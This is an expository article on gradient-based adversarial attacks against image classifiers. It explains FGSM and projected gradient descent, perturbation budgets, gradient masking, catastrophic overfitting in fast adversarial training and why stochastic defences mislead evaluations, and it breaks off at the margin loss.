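# Gradient-based attacks on neural networks (FGSM and projected gradient descent) and why they fail against stochastic models

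## Input gradients, perturbation budgets and stochastic models

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed by a small amount so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. In the standard case, an attacker shifts the pixel values of a photograph by a few brightness steps, too little for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly now labels it "ostrich". To find the change, the attacker usually differentiates the network's error with respect to the pixels and moves the pixels in the direction that increases the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Both work only where the derivative is informative. They have failed against many stochastic models, which are classifiers that draw random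 numbers every time they make a prediction. In many cases a better attack later succeeded, so a failed attack does not by itself show that a model is robust.

Earlier work on evading classifiers had dealt with linear models and a few other simple ones. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first published in 2013) used gradient descent against any classifier with a differentiable score. They got malicious PDF files past a detector by adding keywords that occur mainly in legitimate files; five to ten additions defeated a linear classifier almost every time. Also in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and found them in every image network they studied. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations of about 0.06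 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified. The perturbations also worked across networks. When scaled up to 0.1, those computed for one network caused 43% errors in a second network trained on a different half of the data, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. A linear classifier without hidden layers broke at about the same distortion, so depth was not the cause.

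### The classifier and its input gradient

A classifier for $k$ classes takes an input $x$, here an image written as a list of $d$ numbers, and computes one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_k$. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}},$$

and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction misses the true label $y$: it is $L = -\log p_y$, which is zero when the network gives the true class a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and if the first class is the right one the loss is 0.41. An attacker who manages to swap the first two logits raises the loss to 1.41 and changes the label.

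A gradient-based attack uses the same loss as training but differentiates it with respect to the image instead of the weights. During training, the optimizer holds the images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and steps against it to lower the loss. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for every pixel value, then changes the image along it to raise the loss. This takes about as much computation as finding the weight gradient, because backpropagation (the chain rule, applied layer by layer from the output backwards) only has to go one layer further, to the pixels.

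For a small network one can write the result out by hand. Biggio and colleagues did so for a two-class network with a single hidden layer of $m$ sigmoid units. If $g$ is the output, between 0 and 1, $a_k$ the output of hidden unit $k$, $v_{ki}$ the weight from input $i$ to that unit and $w_k$ the weight from the unit to the output, then

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, a_k(1-a_k)\, v_{ki}.$$

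Anyone who has the weights can evaluate the right-hand side. The factor $g(1-g)$ is 0.25 when $g$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $g$ is 0.999, so this network's input gradient is very small wherever the network is very confident.

The gradient is useful because, for a small change $\delta$, the loss at $x+\delta$ is approximately $L(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L$. A random $\delta$ in hundreds or thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the second term almost vanishes. A $\delta$ in the direction of the gradient makes that term as large as possible for its length. This largely explains why strong random noise did so much less damage to the MNIST networks than a faint perturbation computed by an optimizer.

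### The attacker's problem

The attacks in this literature are mostly attempts to solve one optimization problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The pixel values must also stay within their valid range. Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Both versions remain in use, but a fixed budget makes models easier to compare, and most benchmarks use one.

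The norm determines which changes count as small. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 (some papers write 0.031) lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by the full 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, but the usual $\ell_2$ budget on this dataset is only 0.5. With that budget, the attacker can shift one colour value by half its range, or every value by a little over two steps.

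These budgets are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, use 8/255 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The budget has to be small enough that the true label cannot change, since otherwise an answer counted as wrong might be correct. Real attackers are not bound by such limits and can rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledge this but argue that a model that fails against bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, although withstanding bounded perturbations does not guarantee that it will withstand realistic attacks.

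A perturbation budget is one part of a threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the network must give a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses targeted attacks on ImageNet because the dataset has many closely related classes, so an untargeted attack could succeed with an uninteresting error, such as labeling a German shepherd as a Doberman. A defender who wants to make a strong claim should show that even untargeted attacks fail.

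Attackers' knowledge is divided mainly into white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights and a full description of the defence, and can compute input gradients directly. A black-box attacker has none of this and must query the model or build a substitute. The substitute can be crude. In the PDF experiments, 100 sample files labelled by the target were enough to train a copy, and attacks on the copy worked nearly as well as attacks on the original. Carlini and colleagues nonetheless recommend white-box evaluation, because a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but not vice versa, and because designers cannot count on keeping an algorithm secret.

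### Why a measured robustness is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally it would be measured for the worst case over every perturbation within the budget, but nobody can compute that for a large network. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the inputs that the network still labels correctly. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of them. The robust accuracy is 50%. If a second attack breaks 150 of the remaining 500, the figure falls to 35%. More attacks can lower it further but cannot raise it. Each figure is therefore an upper bound on worst-case robust accuracy, and it may be far too high if the attack was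 poor.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define "obscurity" as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a particular attack achieves. This gap can be large. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images before classifying them, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation, but less than 10% under the attack used by Uesato and colleagues.

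RobustBench tries to limit the problem by running the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every model, and by publishing any lower accuracy that another attack produces. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, which date from 2018 to 2024, have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28% and classified 93.6% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifiers.

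### Models that draw random numbers

RobustBench admits only classifiers that give the same output every time for the same input. A stochastic model does not. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, write it as $f(x,\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the random numbers that the model uses and comes afresh from a distribution $p(\theta)$ at each evaluation. (In this notation $\theta$ is the randomness, which may or may not include the weights.) One realization of $\theta$ is a draw. The model's prediction is the expected value of $f(x,\theta)$ over all possible draws. Since that average is rarely computable, the model takes $S$ draws and uses their mean:

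$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, f(x,\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(x,\theta_s).$$

The estimate's fluctuations shrink slowly as $S$ grows. If the probability that a network gives to "dog" varies between independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 100 draws still has a standard deviation of 0.02. Some models take a vote instead of a mean. One form of randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most frequent label.

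Designers have put the randomness in several places:

- At the input, the model adds noise to the image or resizes it by a random amount before classifying it.
- In the activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next, the model adds noise or switches off a random subset of units. Monte Carlo dropout does the latter. A network that uses dropout in training and turns it off afterwards is deterministic and does not belong here.
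- In the weights, a Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution, inferred from the training data, in place of fixed numbers, so each draw yields a somewhat different network.
- At the output, the model adds noise to the logits. If that noise averages to zero, the expected logits stay exactly as they were, and so do the adversarial examples of the averaged model.

A white-box attacker on a stochastic model knows $p(\theta)$ but not the values that the model will draw. Athalye and colleagues adopt this convention, and Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a fair secret, comparable to a cryptographic key, as long as its distribution is public. A random vector that the designer fixes once and adds to every output would not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. With fresh randomness, the attacker computes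 the perturbation from one set of draws, the attack draws, and the model classifies the result with another, the inference draws. The loss, the input gradient and the boundary between classes all differ somewhat between the two sets.

Even robust accuracy is less clear-cut for a stochastic model, since the model may label the same perturbed image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Croce and colleagues give this as one reason for leaving stochastic models off their leaderboard. Another reason is that randomness adds variance to the attacker's gradient estimates, which weakens standard attacks, often without a matching gain in robustness. They acknowledge that randomization can help and that some proofs of robustness depend on it.

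Failed attacks were hard to interpret even before stochastic defences. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks were much harder to evade with plain gradient descent than the other classifiers. They attributed this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient is close to zero, as it is for a confident network because of the factor $g(1-g)$. For most malicious files, the descent stopped after a few steps. They then added a term to the objective that pulled each file towards regions dense with legitimate ones. This gave the descent a direction to follow where the score was flat, and the networks became much easier to evade. The networks had adversarial examples all along, but the score's gradient did not help find them, a condition now known as gradient masking. When FGSM or PGD fails against a model that draws random numbers, it is similarly unclear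 whether the model is robust or the gradient is useless.

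## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method replaces the attacker's maximization problem with a linear one that has an exact solution. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as a faster alternative to the constrained optimizer used in the earlier MNIST experiments. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass per image.

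### From the linearized loss to a sign

In the linear approximation from the previous section, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g = \nabla_x L$ is the input gradient.

An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets every $\delta_i$ take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximize each product $g_i\delta_i$ separately. Each product is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. The solution is

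$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

and the predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, or $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. The attacker adds $\delta$ to the image and clips any value that has left the valid pixel range.

The size of the gradient affects the predicted rise in loss but not the perturbation. With a gradient of (0.5, −0.02, 0.001) and a budget of 0.1, FGSM moves the three inputs by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, although the first gradient entry is 500 times as large as the third. Dividing the loss by a million changes none of the signs, so the attack stays the same. A small gradient therefore doesn't weaken FGSM unless entries are exactly zero, or so small that rounding error or noise determines their signs.

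Under an $\ell_2$ budget the inputs share a common allowance, and it pays to spend most of it where the gradient is steepest. The best perturbation is then $\delta = \varepsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists as the "Fast Gradient $L_2$" method. In the example it moves the inputs by about 0.1, −0.004 and 0.0002. The gradient's overall length drops out again, but the proportions between its entries remain. Both formulas are special cases of one that holds for any $\ell_p$ norm with $p>1$. With $q$ defined by $1/p+1/q=1$,

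$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

Setting $q=2$ gives the $\ell_2$ step. As $p$ approaches infinity, $q$ approaches 1 and the bracket's exponent approaches 0, so only the gradient's sign remains.

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true label in the loss with the desired wrong label $t$ and changes the input to reduce the loss: $\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x),t))$. A common choice for $t$ is the class the network gives the lowest probability. This version is called Step-LL, for "least likely".

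### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier's logit is the weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves each input by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the logit, so together they add 10. A logit of −5 becomes 5, which raises the probability of the class from 0.7% to 99.3%.

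A perturbation of the same size with random signs has almost no effect. Each input contributes either 0.01 or −0.01, and most of the contributions cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.32$. A typical random perturbation would raise the probability from 0.7% to about 0.9%, or lower it by a similar amount. The gap widens with the number of inputs $n$, because the effect of FGSM grows in proportion to $n$ and that of random signs only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With 100,000 inputs, FGSM would move the logit by 1,000, and random signs would typically move it by about 3.2.

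Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. They argued that linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is sufficient to cause them, whereas others had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They also argued that modern networks behave linearly because their designers wanted them to be easy to train. A ReLU unit, for instance, passes positive values through unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. If this is right, making a model easy to optimize conflicts with making it resistant to small perturbations.

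Their experiments fit the argument. For logistic regression, the linearization of the logit is exact, so FGSM is the strongest possible attack within the budget. A logistic regression model that misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s misclassified 99% of them when they were attacked with a budget of 0.25. On all ten MNIST digits, at the same budget, a linear softmax classifier had an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, had an error rate of 89.4% and an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at a budget of 0.1. These results are poor benchmarks today because a quarter of the brightness range is a large budget, and the CIFAR-10 images had been rescaled, so 0.1 cannot be compared directly with today's 8/255.

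Training on random noise gave networks little protection against FGSM. In a control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 added to each pixel. FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

Later measurements count against the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A ReLU network is linear within each of a huge number of small regions and changes slope at their borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computes exactly where a straight line through the input space crosses these borders. It reports that an image and its FGSM example lie in different regions, with significantly more nonlinearity between them than along a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The finding matters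 less for the attack itself, which can succeed as long as the loss keeps rising along the chosen direction, even if the slope changes many times.

### Curvature inside the budget

FGSM measures the slope at the image itself and then jumps to a corner of the allowed box. If the loss bends before it gets there, the jump can miss. With $s=\mathrm{sign}(g)$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, the loss after a step of size $t$ is approximately

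$$L(x+ts) \approx L(x) + t\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\, s^{\top}Hs .$$

Suppose that $\|g\|_1$ is 4 and $s^{\top}Hs$ is −120. At a budget of 0.1, the linear term adds 0.4 to the loss, but the curvature term subtracts 0.6, so the attack lowers the loss by 0.2. The gradient direction was useful but the step was too long, since a step of 0.033 in the same direction would have raised the loss by 0.067. An iterative attack avoids much of this error by recomputing the gradient after each short step.

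In an ordinary network the curvature is usually mild enough for FGSM to work, but training on FGSM examples can change that. Goodfellow and colleagues were the first to train this way, with a loss that gave equal weight to each original image and to its FGSM version, recomputed from the current weights. The error rate of their maxout network under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial examples computed on the undefended network caused a 19.6% error rate in the new one, higher than the rate for examples computed on the new network itself. This looks suspicious in hindsight, because an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who uses perturbations computed on another model.

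Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how this can happen. Training on FGSM examples minimizes $L(f(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}),y)$, and a sufficiently flexible network can make this small in two ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss. Or its loss surface can bend so sharply around each training image that the gradient no longer leads to the harmful perturbations:

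$$L\big(f(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}),y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big).$$

The training loss doesn't show which of the two outcomes occurred, because it is computed only on examples that FGSM produces. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. They found it in an Inception v3 image classifier that Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet with Step-LL examples. Step-LL reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on a standard Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradient was longer on average than the standard network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), but it pointed in the wrong direction for increasing the loss.

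The perturbations had also become weaker in general. Those that Tramèr and colleagues computed on the trained network gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the standard network. If the network had only learned to resist ordinary Step-LL perturbations, the ones computed on it would still have been effective against other networks.

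### A random first step

If the misleading curvature is confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, an attacker can step out of it before measuring the gradient. The randomized attack R+FGSM spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on random signs and the rest on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(r),\quad r\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(f(x'),y)\big).$$

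No pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, and the attack still computes only one gradient. Tramèr and colleagues tested the Step-LL version with $\varepsilon = 16/256$ and a random step of $\varepsilon/2$. The error rates below are top-1 error rates on ImageNet.

| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Step-LL | 69.6% | 26.6% |
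| Step-LL computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then Step-LL | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Measured with Step-LL alone, the trained network seems to lose less than five percentage points of accuracy to the attack. Using half the perturbation budget for a first step with random signs more than doubles the error rate. On this network, a random first step even worked better than a first step along the gradient, so the gradient near the images was a less useful direction than a random one. On the four other networks in the test, two gradient steps worked better, as expected.

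Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on R+FGSM examples correctly classified over 90% of such examples, but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack. They instead took some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot influence. This helped against perturbations transferred from other models, but white-box attacks with several steps or a random start still succeeded about as often as before.

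### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers kept returning to single-step training because training on PGD examples requires several gradient computations on each batch of images before the weights are updated. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that training on FGSM examples with a random start could produce robust networks much faster, and they identified its characteristic failure, called catastrophic overfitting. Robustness to multi-step attacks rises normally for a while, then collapses within about one epoch (one pass through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM stays high or increases.

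Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded such a collapse in a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10, a ten-step attack, fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Between the last healthy checkpoint and the next one, 100 batches later, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0, so the training attack was now pushing images in a direction unrelated to the harmful one. Accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80% over the same 100 batches. Someone watching only the training loss and ordinary accuracy would have thought training was going well.

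Collapsed networks can look robust under weak tests even when they have no robustness. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with randomly started FGSM at a budget of 16/255. Its final accuracy was 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD. Even an attack with a few steps may not reveal the problem. In Pan's run, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% after the collapse.

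A shorter FGSM step can be enough, however. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The training examples had all been the same large distance from the original images, so the network had learned to classify points at that distance without becoming robust at shorter distances. Training had produced the same overshoot as in the numerical example. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found the first signs of this overshoot before the collapse, when a few training perturbations lowered the loss they were supposed to raise.

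Researchers agree less about the cause. Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. In their account, the FGSM perturbations come to carry a pattern specific to each class, and the network learns to predict the label from that pattern. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images restored some robustness, but the collapse soon recurred. Pan attributes the problem to the weights. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the robustness. Because the loss differs so little, almost nothing in training pushes the weights back. The two accounts are compatible, since Zhao and colleagues address what the collapsed network responds to, while Pan addresses why the optimizer does not correct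 it.

Whether the problem is solved depends on the dataset. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented over twenty fast training methods and ran each three times under identical conditions. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack in roughly a third to half of the training time of the best multi-step method, which reached 50.49%. But some methods' results varied widely between runs. ELLE, which penalizes nonlinearity in the loss, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. The benchmark also keeps each run's best checkpoint, judged by PGD-10 on held-out images, so a run that collapses late can still get a respectable score. Plain FGSM training scores 37.28% this way.

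Newer methods make collapse rarer but don't rule it out. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step with an $\ell_p$ step and reports 49.62% on CIFAR-10 with 1.42 times the compute of FGSM training. The same recipe with the ordinary sign step collapsed in one of three runs. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than eight points. This gave 50.45% in four runs without a collapse, whereas half of the runs without the reset collapsed. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset depends on the average still being robust, and it did not rescue plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

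Methods that work well on CIFAR-10 do not reliably work on other datasets. N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before the gradient step, does well on CIFAR-10, but Teymourian and colleagues measured only 1.90% accuracy for it under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset with fine textures. Their own method, SORA, reached 35.54% by adapting the step to the curvature. It compares the slope at the original image with the slope at the perturbed one, and the weight update provides the second slope with almost no extra computation. In the numerical example, the slope falls to 40% of its initial value after a step of 0.02, so the loss should peak at $0.02/(1-0.4)\approx 0.033$, and SORA would shorten the next steps. SORA rarely needed to shorten the steps on CIFAR-10 but adjusted them throughout training on PathMNIST. A search over the settings of the older methods found none that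 worked well on both datasets.

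## Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids much of FGSM's overshoot by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because optimization methods usually minimize a function, and increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

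### The algorithm

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and $T$ steps, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Draw every entry of the starting perturbation $\delta^0$ at random between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and clip $x+\delta^0$ to the valid pixel range.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, $g^t = \nabla_x L(f(x+\delta^t),y)$.
3. Take a step, $u = \delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t)$.
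4. Project: clip every entry of $u$ to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, then clip $x+u$ to the valid pixel range. The result is $\delta^{t+1}$.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until $T$ steps are done.
6. Start again from a new random point, as often as the computing budget allows. The attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong label.

Projection replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it adjusts each entry separately. With a budget of 8 brightness steps, a pixel value of 250 can range from 242 to 255.

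Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the step becomes $\alpha\, g^t/\|g^t\|_2$, and the projection scales down the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the budget. With a budget of 1, the perturbation (1.2, 0.5) has length 1.3 and shrinks to about (0.92, 0.38), whereas $\ell_\infty$ clipping would give (1, 0.5). Clipping to the pixel range afterwards never lengthens the perturbation, because the original image lies within that range.

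In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio used nearly the same loop as a multi-step form of FGSM. Their version, the basic iterative method, starts at the original image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses random starting points instead. As in R+FGSM, a random start helps against misleading curvature close to the image. It also makes restarts worthwhile, because on a deterministic model every run from the same point would follow the same path.

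### A worked example

Suppose the loss depends on two inputs, $L = \delta_1 - (\delta_2 - 0.2)^2$, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1. Its maximum is 1, at (1, 0.2). The gradient is $(1,\, -2(\delta_2-0.2))$, which is (1, 0.4) at the origin. Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the loss is only 0.36 because the second input is far past its best value of 0.2.

PGD with a step size of 0.25, started at the origin to keep the comparison simple, takes this path:

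| Step | Point | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −0.04 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.2475 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.46 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.7475 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 0.96 |
| 5 | (1, 0.25) | 0.9975 |

After the first step, the second gradient entry turns negative and the attack corrects its direction. Step 5 would move the first input to 1.25, but the projection brings it back to 1. From then on, the attack alternates between the last two points and never gets closer to the maximum, so an attacker should keep the best point found instead of the latest one. Much smaller steps would avoid the overshoot but require computing far more gradients. With a step size of 0.01, five steps only reach (0.05, 0.05), where the loss is 0.0275.

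### Training against PGD

Mądry and colleagues proposed PGD as a training method as well as an attack. They wrote robust training as a min-max problem over the network's weights $w$:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images the attacker finds. For each batch, the trainer runs PGD on the current network, replaces the images with the perturbed ones and updates the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the perturbations as fixed during that update. Under the theorem, if the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at the worst-case perturbation gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't hold exactly here, because ReLU networks aren't differentiable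 everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial training loss fall steadily.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports results for PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, training used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 and a perturbation limit of 0.3. FGSM reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of unmodified digits correctly and 89.3% under the paper's strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, training used seven steps of size 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. The resulting network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture trained normally.

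The CIFAR-10 network was 64.2% accurate on seven-step PGD examples computed on an independently trained copy of it, and 86.0% accurate on those computed on an ordinarily trained copy. Direct attacks lowered its accuracy more than either, a reassuring contrast with the FGSM-trained networks of the previous section, against which transferred examples were often stronger than direct ones.

Network size affects whether training against PGD works. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks this way, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training gave them good accuracy. Classifying every point in a box around each image correctly requires a more complicated decision boundary than classifying only the images, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

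### The restart experiment

The inner problem looked intractable because the loss is not concave and can have many local maxima, so earlier researchers had linearized it. To see how much the maxima differ, Mądry and colleagues chose a few test images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the box around each one until the loss levelled off.

The runs ended at many different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to each other. Yet the losses at these maxima were almost the same, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, although the losses were far lower on the PGD-trained ones.

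If nearly every run reaches about the same loss, a few runs are enough to estimate it. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no other first-order attack, meaning one based only on input gradients, would find much better maxima. A network that resists PGD would then resist all first-order attacks. They compared this with cryptography, which also defines security against attackers with limited computing power. The conjecture and PGD's simplicity made PGD an obvious standard test.

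The experiment cannot rule out rare, isolated maxima with a much higher loss, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. Similar losses across runs also do not show that the model is robust. If its gradient is uninformative throughout the box, 100,000 runs can all stop at a similarly low loss while adversarial examples exist elsewhere in the box. The conjecture also does not cover attacks that work without gradients, one of which later did slightly better than gradient attacks on Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network.

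### Step size and number of steps

A basic check on any PGD setting is whether the attack can cross the allowed box, which is $2\varepsilon$ wide. With $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, this requires $T\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues' seven training steps of 2/255 cover a distance of at most 14/255 in a box 16/255 wide, so they can reach an edge from the middle but cannot cross from one side to the other. A common current setting, used for example in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), is a step size of $\varepsilon/10$ with 20 or 100 steps. Twenty such steps are exactly enough to cross the box.

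Beyond that point, the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps, using step sizes from $\varepsilon/100$ to $2\varepsilon$. Momentum carries part of the previous movement into the next step. At most step sizes, the loss levelled off after a few steps. Very small steps delayed the plateau but didn't lead to a better result. They traced the plateau to the fixed step size, which isn't adjusted for how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising.

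### Cross-entropy and margin losses

The attacker wants a wrong label, but cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and each of the others about 0.089. The cross-entropy is 1.61, but the label is still correct. If the true class instead has a probability of 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, the cross-entropy is only 0.80, but the label is wrong. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy may therefore end at the first outcome instead of the second.

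Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a loss that compares the true class directly with its strongest competitor:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y .$$

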